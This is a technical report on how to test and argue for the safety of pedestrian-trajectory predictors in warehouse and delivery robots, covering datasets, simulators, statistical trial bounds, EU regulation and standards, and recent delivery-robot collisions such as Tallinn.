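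Tang and colleagues base their main conclusions on the real data and use the simulator only for extra stress tests and for comparing parts of their method. This seems right, because their method reduced the mean squared range error by 51% in simulation compared with an earlier method, but by only 18% on the real data.

The stress tests increased one kind of error at a time, with the layout and the vehicle's path fixed. The score was the overlap between the estimated and true work zones, where 1 is perfect. Adding up to 4 m of range noise lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.38, while multiplying the NLOS bias by five lowered it to 0.19. The two stresses aren't equal in size, but the result fits the earlier calculations, in which random errors largely cancelled and persistent ones didn't. The study included no pedestrians, so a warehouse would need measurements from tags worn by its own staff.

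### Recordings from a robot's viewpoint

Testing on real tracker output means testers don't have to guess what the errors look like. EgoTraj-Bench, a dataset by Liu and colleagues, contains 36,947 pairs of robot tracks and overhead recordings from 210 minutes of video. The 0.21 m error given earlier for one predictor on this dataset counts only the best of 20 forecasts. With a single forecast, that predictor's error was 0.84 m, while Liu and colleagues' own predictor had an error of 0.70 m.

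The dataset also includes only people with at least three valid positions in their history, which excludes workers who have just come round a corner. Liu and colleagues haven't separated the effects of the different kinds of error, so developers still need to inject faults to separate them.

Developers should also check where the true positions used for scoring come from. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) tests a predictor on tracks that a robot recorded on a campus in Linz, Austria. If the later positions used for scoring also come from the robot's sensors, any constant sensor error cancels out of the score, as it does in conformal calibration.

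The usual scores leave out people whom the robot missed or invented. Saadatnejad, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *JRDB-Traj*, include them. Their measure pairs forecasts with real people, averages the distances and adds a 5 m penalty for each person or forecast left over. Suppose there are ten people, nine with forecast errors of 0.3 m and one whom the robot missed. The score is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.3 + 5}{10} = 0.77\ \text{m} ,$$

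compared with an ADE of 0.3 m. The measure has a weakness, however. If the robot also invents a person far away, the measure pairs that forecast with the missed person, caps the distance at 5 m and still gives 0.77 m. It also gives the same penalty for a missed person in the robot's path as for one across the hall. Separate counts of missed and false people near the robot's path would be more useful for safety.

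Lighting also affects detection. In a manual check of 300 frames from a mobile robot's dataset, *MobileOcc* (2025) found that the detector missed more people at night but made few false detections. A robot that will work in dim warehouse aisles should be tested in them, because a daytime recording would understate missed detections, the more dangerous kind of error.

### Crowd simulators

Few crowd simulators include realistic sensing. The 2025 survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* notes that the widely used CrowdNav does not support multiple sensor types and that SocNavGym lacks sensor realism.

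*Follow-Bench 2.0* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent exception, a 3D simulator in which a robot has to follow one person through a crowd. The robot uses simulated cameras and LiDAR, so it can lose the person behind others or follow the wrong one. Averaged across scenes, the best system succeeded in 51.6% of runs and avoided collisions in 68.1%. The four systems that combined a tracker with a planner succeeded in about 94% of runs at a street corner, but no system succeeded in any run in a cluttered park.

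In an earlier 2D version that gave planners everyone's true position, the best planner aimed for a fixed point relative to the target. With simulated sensing, a planner that followed the target's predicted path succeeded more often (51.6% against 45.2%). Ye and colleagues attribute the reversal to the interaction between perception and planning. This is plausible, but the simulator also changed. Running both planners in the new simulator with true positions would isolate the effect of sensing.

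Ye and colleagues say their success rates shouldn't be read as real-world performance, partly because their simulated pedestrians are rule-based. *FLUX* (2026) criticises other simulators for using pedestrians who move randomly or cooperate perfectly. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) mixes people who adapt to the robot with people who ignore it, which is sensible when nobody knows how much workers will give way.

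*Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) points out that CrowdNav++, another popular simulator, can make results look too good because it lets the robot leave the workspace. The paper therefore counts a boundary crossing as a collision.

A developer can check a simulator by recreating some real trials in it. If the real robot stops for a reflection in nine of 20 passes and the simulated one stops in two, the simulator isn't yet accurate enough to estimate how often the robot will stop on site.

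### Staged trials and supervised operation

Staged trials should include the actual causes of the faults. The developer can put a pane of glass beside the route, load the shelves with real stock and ask people wearing tags to walk away from the robot as well as towards it. A padded dummy on a motorised base can replace the worker in trials that involve a collision course. Overhead cameras should record everyone's true position, including people the robot fails to detect. These trials can expose weak brakes or an unexpected delay, but the participants know that a robot is coming, and a team can stage only a limited number of encounters.

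In supervised operation, the robot does its normal work while someone stands ready to stop it. This is the only one of these tests that includes ordinary staff, traffic and building changes. A careful supervisor can make an unsafe robot look safe, so developers should treat every intervention as a possible collision and replay it in simulation to see what the robot would have done. Supervisors can also lose concentration, as happened in the Tempe crash.

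### How much a collision-free test proves

If each of $n$ independent trials has the same collision probability $p$, the chance of no collision in any of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

If a robot hits no one in a series of independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of hitting someone in an encounter is about 26% after 10 trials, 3% after 100, and 0.3% after 1,000. A robot that would hit someone in a quarter of encounters has more than a 5% chance of passing ten trials.

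The upper bound on the collision rate applies to the mixture of conditions in the test. In the simulator for *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026), only 10% of runs have intermittent sensor failure. If 2,000 runs of this mixture produced no collisions, the bound would be 0.15% for the whole mixture but 1.5% for the 200 runs with failing sensors.

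For continuous operation, the calculation uses hours. If collisions occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours requires

$$T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1/1{,}000} \approx 3{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

without a collision. One robot working eight hours a day would need 375 working days, and ten robots would need seven or eight weeks. A single collision would raise the requirement to about 4,700 hours. The target isn't strict either, since a robot that works 2,000 hours a year could still have two collisions.

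A robot whose true collision rate is acceptable can also fail this test. If that rate is one collision per 2,000 hours, half the permitted rate, the robot has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 hours without a collision.

These figures assume that the hours are independent, that test conditions match later use and that someone would notice every collision. They also assume that the robot stays the same, so a new tracker or a higher speed limit can invalidate the hours already collected. Ten robots in one building encounter the same shift changes and glass, so their hours may provide less information than an equal number of independent hours. The ETH and UCY stop-decision study had a similar problem with neighbouring video frames and calculated its uncertainty from 10 s blocks instead of treating each frame as a separate trial.

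### Whether hard scenarios reduce the burden

Most hours in a warehouse are uneventful, so testing only the dangerous moments saves time, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. Suppose all the risk at blind corners comes from one situation, in which a hidden worker steps out while their tag gives a false distance. If this happens at a fraction $f$ of corners and the robot then hits the worker with probability $c$, the risk per corner is $f \times c$.

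The earlier target was one collision in 50,000 corners. If the situation occurs at one corner in 1,000, the robot can meet the target with $c$ as high as 2%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 149 trials without a collision, which a developer could stage with a dummy in a few days. Testing at ordinary corners instead would take about 150,000 corners without a collision.

The reduction in trials depends on knowing how often the situation occurs. If it happens at one corner in 200, the same 149 trials can only support a claim that the risk is below one in 10,000. The developer therefore has to count such situations on site and allow for uncertainty in the count. The trials must also be at least as hard as the real situations, with the same range of walking speeds, body angles and floor conditions.

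The calculation also assumes that the robot never hits anyone in any other situation. Targeted trials are the most efficient way to test known hazards, but they can't limit the estimated collision rate from hazards nobody has thought of. Test designers would probably not have anticipated the mirrored person that appeared 11 hours into one LiDAR's run. Evidence about such hazards has to come from ordinary operation, and it takes about 3,000 collision-free hours to support a claim of less than one collision per 1,000 hours.

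## Safety cases, standards and field evidence

Stopping tests, staged trials and collision-free hours each support a different claim about a robot, and none alone justifies letting it drive among people. A safety case combines such evidence with a claim, which states what is safe, where and to what degree, and an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. Developers can easily leave out the argument, for example by offering a low average displacement error as proof that a robot is safe.

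### A short case for the warehouse robot

The main claim could be that the robot hits a worker at no more than one blind corner in 50,000, the target used earlier, with a similar limit for open aisles. Suppose the operator lets the robot drive at up to 1.5 m/s in clear aisles and pass a visible worker at 0.5 m/s with 1 m of clearance, but slows it to 0.64 m/s at blind corners. In this design, a safety scanner triggers the protective stop without using the tracker or the forecast.

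The table gives each hazard one main protection and the assumption behind it.

| Hazard | Main protection | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden worker steps out of a side aisle | Site rule: 0.64 m/s at every listed corner | The list is complete and nobody runs |
| A visible worker walks towards the robot | Protective stop | The brakes perform as measured, even on the worst floor |
| A worker turns into the robot's path as it passes | Predictor | Workers turn as they did in the calibration recordings |
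| The tracker loses a visible worker | Protective stop | The worker crosses the scanner's plane |
| Glass produces a ghost | Planner, which ignores forecasts that come through fixed glass | The wall map is up to date and the robot knows its own position |
| A tag's measured distance is too long | Planner, which uses tags only as a reason to slow down | None about tag wearing |
| The robot stops suddenly in front of a trolley | Site rule: staff keep trolleys well back | Staff follow the rule |

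The predictor is the main protection in only one row. At 0.5 m/s, the worst-case calculation requires 1.56 m of separation, so the scanner's zone has to be smaller than that during a pass. A worker who turns may then reach the robot before it stops, which takes 0.8 s. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the predictor seldom forecasts a clear path when a worker will turn into it within 0.8 s. This requirement is much narrower than accuracy over 4.8 s, and a developer can test it with overhead cameras.

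The assumption about tags would become important if the operator found 0.64 m/s too slow and let the robot take corners at 1.5 m/s whenever no tag responded. Suppose, as before, that someone is about to step out at 10% of corners and 5% of those people have no working tag. If one in 20 of the untagged people is on a collision course and the robot can't stop in time, it hits someone at

$$0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.00025$$

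of corners, or one in 4,000. That is more than 12 times the target, and at 200 corners a day it means a collision every 20 days. To meet the target, no more than 0.4% of the people stepping out could be without a working tag. Confirming this with 95% confidence would take about 750 spot checks without a single missing tag. Even then, shelving could block the signal from a working one. Slowing down at every corner is a better basis for the case because it works whether or not people wear their tags.

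If staff install a glass partition without adding it to the wall map, the robot may brake for people it wrongly predicts will walk through the glass. If they remove a partition but leave it on the map, the planner will ignore forecasts of people walking through the gap. The second error is more dangerous, so the operator should delete a partition from the map before anyone takes it down, and add a new one only once it is in place.

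Critics often object that the people who write safety cases want the robot approved and look for evidence that it is safe. A separate reviewer can counter this by trying to show how each row of the table could fail. For the corner rule, the reviewer might look for an unlisted blind corner, such as one created by a stack of pallets every Friday.

### What European law requires

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will be the main law for new warehouse robots in the European Union from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. After that date, dealers can still sell robots that reached the market earlier under the old directive.

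How the regulation affects a predictor depends on whether the predictor performs a safety function. The regulation defines this as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A predictor arguably performs one if the robot passes a worker at close range because the forecast shows a clear path, but not if the robot always keeps the full worst-case separation.

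The regulation has a special category for safety functions that rely on "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Systems in this category require a third-party conformity assessment, according to the European Parliament's summary. The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". A predictor that keeps learning on the robot clearly fits the description, but one trained once and then frozen may not. The distinction is a reasonable way to control changes after sale, but it is a poor guide to risk because a frozen predictor can be just as wrong about where a worker behind a shelf will go.

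The requirements for control systems also prohibit changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. This could affect conformal methods that adjust their prediction regions during use. A fixed minimum radius would be easier to justify.

*The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary from the European farm-machinery industry association CEMA, describes the new rules for autonomous mobile machines. They allow for a supervisor who receives alerts and can stop or restart the machine. The machine must travel safely within a defined area, using physical borders or obstacle detection, so a robot could meet the rules as described without a trajectory predictor.

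In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act so that most of its high-risk requirements, which would have been a second set for manufacturers to meet, no longer apply directly to machinery. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, published by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that manufacturers should in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the Act.

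The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on matters such as robustness, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. These must apply by 2 August 2028, so the Machinery Regulation could apply for about 18 months without them. They will cover only AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, which generally means safety components of products that need third-party assessment. Whether a frozen predictor must meet them could therefore also depend on the meaning of "self-evolving".

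### What voluntary standards add

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. But if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

ISO 13482 is the relevant standard for service robots. The 2014 edition was still current in June 2026, when its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. The new edition isn't intended for industrial or medical applications, so the driverless-truck standard still applies to the warehouse robot. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), an earlier draft of the new edition, contains no requirements for robots taking part in road traffic, so a delivery robot that crosses streets would need other evidence for that part of its safety case.

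UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, is built around the safety case. It covers what the safety case should address, but doesn't set a pass mark for the product's performance.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report, so it provides information rather than requirements. It distinguishes between AI inside a safety function and a conventional safety function that protects people from AI-controlled equipment. In the warehouse, a predictor that permits a close pass is AI inside a safety function, while the scanner's protective stop is a conventional safety function. The developer should decide whether the worker's protection depends on the predictor or the stop before choosing what to test.

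ISO/IEC's planned specification, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, is meant to go further by setting requirements. It became a registered project in May 2024 and was still in development in January 2025, so it is worth checking its status before citing it. The proposal for Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, covers guidance on the same two uses of AI.

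None of these laws and standards appears to set a test for trajectory prediction. The Machinery Regulation's requirements for control systems don't include one, and the published scopes of the ISO and ISO/IEC documents don't mention one. A standard way to count forecasts that wrongly show a clear path would be more useful than a compulsory ADE threshold, and each operator could then set a limit to suit the site.

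### Injuries involving delivery robots

Injury reports can show hazards that a safety case missed. In three recent cases involving delivery robots, the public evidence consists mostly of allegations and company statements.

A 32-year-old cyclist says that an Uber Eats robot suddenly moved in front of him in Jersey City, New Jersey, on 22 October 2025. 이 (2026), citing NBC and NJ.com, reports that he alleges a concussion and a broken collarbone and plans to sue. Avride, which made the robot, confirmed an incident but declined to give details because of the legal proceedings. It said it programs its robots to follow traffic and safety rules strictly. No court has established the cause, and the accounts don't show whether the robot detected the cyclist or forecast his path.

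According to 이, Avride described on its website ultrasonic sensors that stop the robot at once when an unexpected object appears, and promised that collisions with people or obstacles never happen. Stopping at once doesn't rule out a collision, even if the sensors work perfectly. A cyclist travelling at 5 m/s who reacts in 1 s and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 9.2 m to stop. If the robot moves into the cyclist's path and stops when the cyclist is 3 m away, the cyclist can only swerve or hit it. To prevent this, the robot has to forecast the cyclist's path before it moves, or wait until the way is clear.

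The Arizona case is also unproven. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reports that a 73-year-old woman is suing Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its robots pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reported the lawsuit in July 2026. If the allegation is true, faults in detection, the protective stop or the restart rules would be more likely explanations than a bad forecast, at least for the later impacts, because a robot doesn't need to predict the path of someone it is already touching.

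There is more public information about the collision in Tallinn, Estonia, at about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026. ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* cites the city's transport company, TLT, which said that a Bolt delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light, and that the bus driver and other road users confirmed this. The driver braked sharply, several standing passengers fell, and up to nine were injured. The bus hit the robot and pushed it along the road.

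Starship, which developed the robot, attributes the crossing to a misread signal. In El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, the company's head of operations says that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system. Starship also says that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position and that its light sensor didn't work properly. Two days after the collision, MixNews' *Робот уехал, пассажиры пострадали* (2026) reported that there were no final conclusions about cause or responsibility.

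The Tallinn incident is therefore not evidence of a failure in pedestrian forecasting. It is still relevant to safety cases because Starship also said that the lack of approaching vehicles may have influenced the robot's decision to cross. A check for traffic should guard against a misread signal, but a bus did arrive. It is unclear from the published statements whether the robot failed to detect the bus, detected it too late or misjudged its path.

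The companies also disagree about what happened next. TLT said the robot left before the police arrived. Starship said the robot contacted its support team, moved to the kerb and stayed for about ten minutes (ERR News, *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*). Starship considered the situation clear because the bus had left and no emergency vehicles had come.

Estonian rules can leave injuries unreported because they require the operator to notify the emergency services only if it can recognise that someone is hurt, for example through a camera. In the Tallinn incident, the injured people were inside the bus, where the robot's cameras were unlikely to show them. Estonia's Transport Administration said that its accident register had no casualties involving delivery robots, but added that some incidents might not have reached the police.

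### Why total mileage is weak evidence

After the Tallinn collision, Starship pointed to its record, which it put at 11 million deliveries, 24 million km and more than 4,000 successful passes through that junction (Rhein-Zeitung, *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter*, 2026).

These numbers are large enough to make it unlikely that the robots misread every red light. But if only 1% of the passes combined darkness, a lit billboard and a faulty sensor, the record would contain just 40 relevant passes. Even 40 passes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7% in those conditions. The passes counted as "successful" may also include crossings on red when no vehicle was coming.

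Mileage is weak evidence for a predictor because a robot on an empty pavement adds kilometres without testing any forecasts. A more useful denominator would be the number of times someone came within a few metres of the robot's planned path, counted separately for blind corners, darkness and crowds. The company's total also combines distance from several countries and probably many software versions, some of which the company may no longer use.

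### What operators should record and disclose

To find out whether a forecast contributed to an incident, an investigator needs to know what the robot detected, forecast and did. The log should include the tracks, the forecasts with their stated uncertainty, the planner's commands and the state of the protective stop. It should also include the software, map and calibration in use and any action by a remote operator.

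Forecasts take little storage. A robot that forecasts 12 positions for each of ten people ten times a second, at 8 bytes per position, produces about 280 MB in an eight-hour day. Raw LiDAR and camera data take far more, so the robot could keep them only for the 30 s around a collision, a hard stop or a complaint. The robot might fail to detect a worker without any of these happening, so it should also save raw data from short periods chosen at random. Staff may reasonably object to constant filming, and tracks without images would be enough for most of the day.

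An investigator can replay a collision with the person's true path in place of the forecast. If the planner gives the same commands, a perfect predictor wouldn't have prevented the collision. If the planner brakes instead, the forecast probably contributed. The true path has to come from a separate camera or a careful reconstruction, not from the robot's own tracking of the person. The replay is less reliable after the first changed command, since the person might have reacted differently.

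The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to be able to log updates to safety software and keep that log for five years. For autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour, it also requires data on safety-related decisions to remain available for one year. Both records serve only to show an authority, after a reasoned request, that the machine meets the regulation's requirements. The regulation gives injured people and outside researchers no access to them. If a manufacturer decides that its predictor has no safety function, the requirements might not cover its forecasts.

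Operators should publish more than the law requires. Useful figures would be the numbers of collisions, injuries, hard stops, remote interventions and close encounters for each software version. Companies may worry that counting carefully will make them look more dangerous than their competitors. That worry is fair while each company uses its own definitions, but a regulator could reduce it by setting common ones. Operators could give detailed sensor data to an independent investigator if publishing them would expose private information.

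### When to revise the case

The table shows what an operator should recheck after a change to the robot or the building, or after an incident.

| Change | What it may invalidate | Check before returning to normal speeds |
|---|---|---|
| New predictor or tracker | Forecast regions and earlier collision-free hours | Repeat the fault tests and recalibrate with the robot driving |
| New tags or radio settings | Measured UWB errors | Test with wearers facing towards and away from the robot |
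| Moved shelving or glass | Corner list and wall map | Survey the route again |
| Higher speed, heavier load or new floor | Stopping distance | Measure the brakes again |
| New shift pattern or visitors | Assumptions about how people move | Record people under the new conditions |
| Collision, near miss or unexplained stop | Possibly any row of the case | Replay the event and find the assumption that failed |

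The legal threshold for a "substantial modification" is much higher. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change qualifies only if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. A planned predictor update that doubled the rate of falsely clear forecasts wouldn't meet this definition, but it would undermine the warehouse case, so operators shouldn't use the definition to decide when to retest.

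They also can't rely on collisions to detect a change, because the target allows only about one a year. Forecast errors give a much earlier warning. Suppose the safety case assumes that 5% of forecasts near corners miss their region, and overhead cameras check 200 separate encounters a week. If the assumption is correct, the expected number of misses is ten a week, and 18 or more would occur in only about 1% of weeks, so 18 is a reasonable threshold for investigating. If the true rate had doubled to 10%, misses would reach that threshold in the first week about 70% of the time.

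In Tallinn, Starship said that its safety improvements would be mainly in software. To test the change, it could replay the recorded approach and then stage similar crossings at night, with the billboard lit and the light sensor disabled. It should also retest ordinary crossings, because a robot that now waits for a clearer signal might stop in the road or hesitate in front of pedestrians. The 24 million km driven before the update are not evidence of how the updated robot behaves.
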